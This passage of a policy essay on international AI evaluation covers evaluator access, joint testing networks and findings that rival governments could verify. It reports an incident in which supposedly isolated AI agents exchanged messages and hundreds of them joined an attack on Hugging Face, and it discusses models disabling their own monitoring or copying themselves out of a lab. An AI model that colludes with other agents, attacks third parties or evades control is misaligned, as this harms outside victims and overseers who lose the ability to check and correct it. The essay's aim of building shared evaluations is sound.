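The work was also unevenly divided. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in all three tests and found that the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling answers in an earlier test to designing tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but no document shows it running a model. They note that this does not prove Kenya could not have done so. They found a similar division in twelve African evaluation projects, where people who designed a test but did not control the computers and model access it needed never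 had more than partial independence. A government in Kenya's position therefore has to take the answers in a joint test on trust, even if it can vouch for the questions.

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no further joint test published by the network. The network did complete its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators, around the time its members met in Seoul that summer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on an American standards document and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The United States is still listed as a member, so the administration that voted against the UN Panel has apparently been willing to stay in a body that works on measurement and gives no verdicts.

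### Access in late 2026

The summer's incidents led to better access for at least some evaluators. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August on how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Black-box testing could not have produced those numbers, because they come from records of what the agents wrote to one another, which METR saw only after the attack.

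In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an announcement that month of a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consultancy. It also cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation and reporting that members of the US House introduced in July, and an October Reuters investigation into a fight over how much of such reviews the public will see.

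An embedded evaluator could see internal tests and unreleased models, which would largely answer the objection that experts lack evidence. But if the report stays confidential, the UN Panel cannot cite it and other governments cannot check it. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator also has some influence over her, even if it never asks her to change anything. An American consultancy's private assurance about an American model is unlikely to persuade the Chinese government, and the US government would probably also doubt a Chinese ministry's assurance about a Chinese model.

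### Findings that rivals could accept without trust

The case against missile defence reached Moscow partly because Soviet physicists could do the calculations themselves, without having to trust American data or intentions. Accepting the conclusion also revealed no secrets and imposed similar limits on both sides. Some findings about AI meet these conditions reasonably well.

Results from open models are the easiest to check. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, American or Chinese laboratories can repeat each other's tests. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so American testers can examine those without permission. Most of the leading American models are closed, which gives Chinese testers fewer chances to do the same. Beijing could fairly complain that findings from open models would mostly be about Chinese products.

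Findings about methods are also easy to share. An evaluator in Shanghai can use the finding that AI judges are too lenient, no matter who discovered it, and it does not make either country look worse. Definitions are easy to share too, as the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary shows. Two governments that define a serious incident the same way can at least tell whether they are discussing the same event.

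An incident with an outside victim leaves evidence that the developer does not control. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack several days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. If a victim were willing to share its records, foreign experts could examine them without relying on the developer's account.

Rival states could also agree on dangers from third parties, such as a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, because neither gains if he succeeds. But the evidence of such a danger may help him. In one of the network's publications this year, Canada's institute recommended being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding the most sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Rivals would then have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it, unless each repeated the evaluation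 in secret.

Other findings would need much more trust. A claim about an unreleased model depends on data that only its developer and perhaps one government have seen. If a report ranked American and Chinese models by safety, the side that came second would see the ranking as advertising for the other. Neither side can check an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI, and a government that thought it was ahead would suspect that a high estimate was meant to slow it down.

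Governments could share their plans for an emergency even if they never agreed on such an estimate. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and public bodies would state in advance what they would do if, for example, a model copied itself out of a laboratory. He has a single public authority in mind, but two rival states could exchange similar plans. Neither side would learn from them how likely the event is, and either might be lying, but each would have some idea of what to expect from the other.

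Loss of control is the hardest subject to handle in this way because the most relevant models are secret. Experts from both countries could agree on a test for it, such as whether a model tries to disable its own monitoring. Each government could then run the test at home on its companies' models, much as three institutes ran the same cyber tests separately in 2025. Neither would have to reveal its results or believe the other's. A government that found its companies' models evading control would have a reason to act whatever its rival was doing, because those models would be running in its own country's laboratories.
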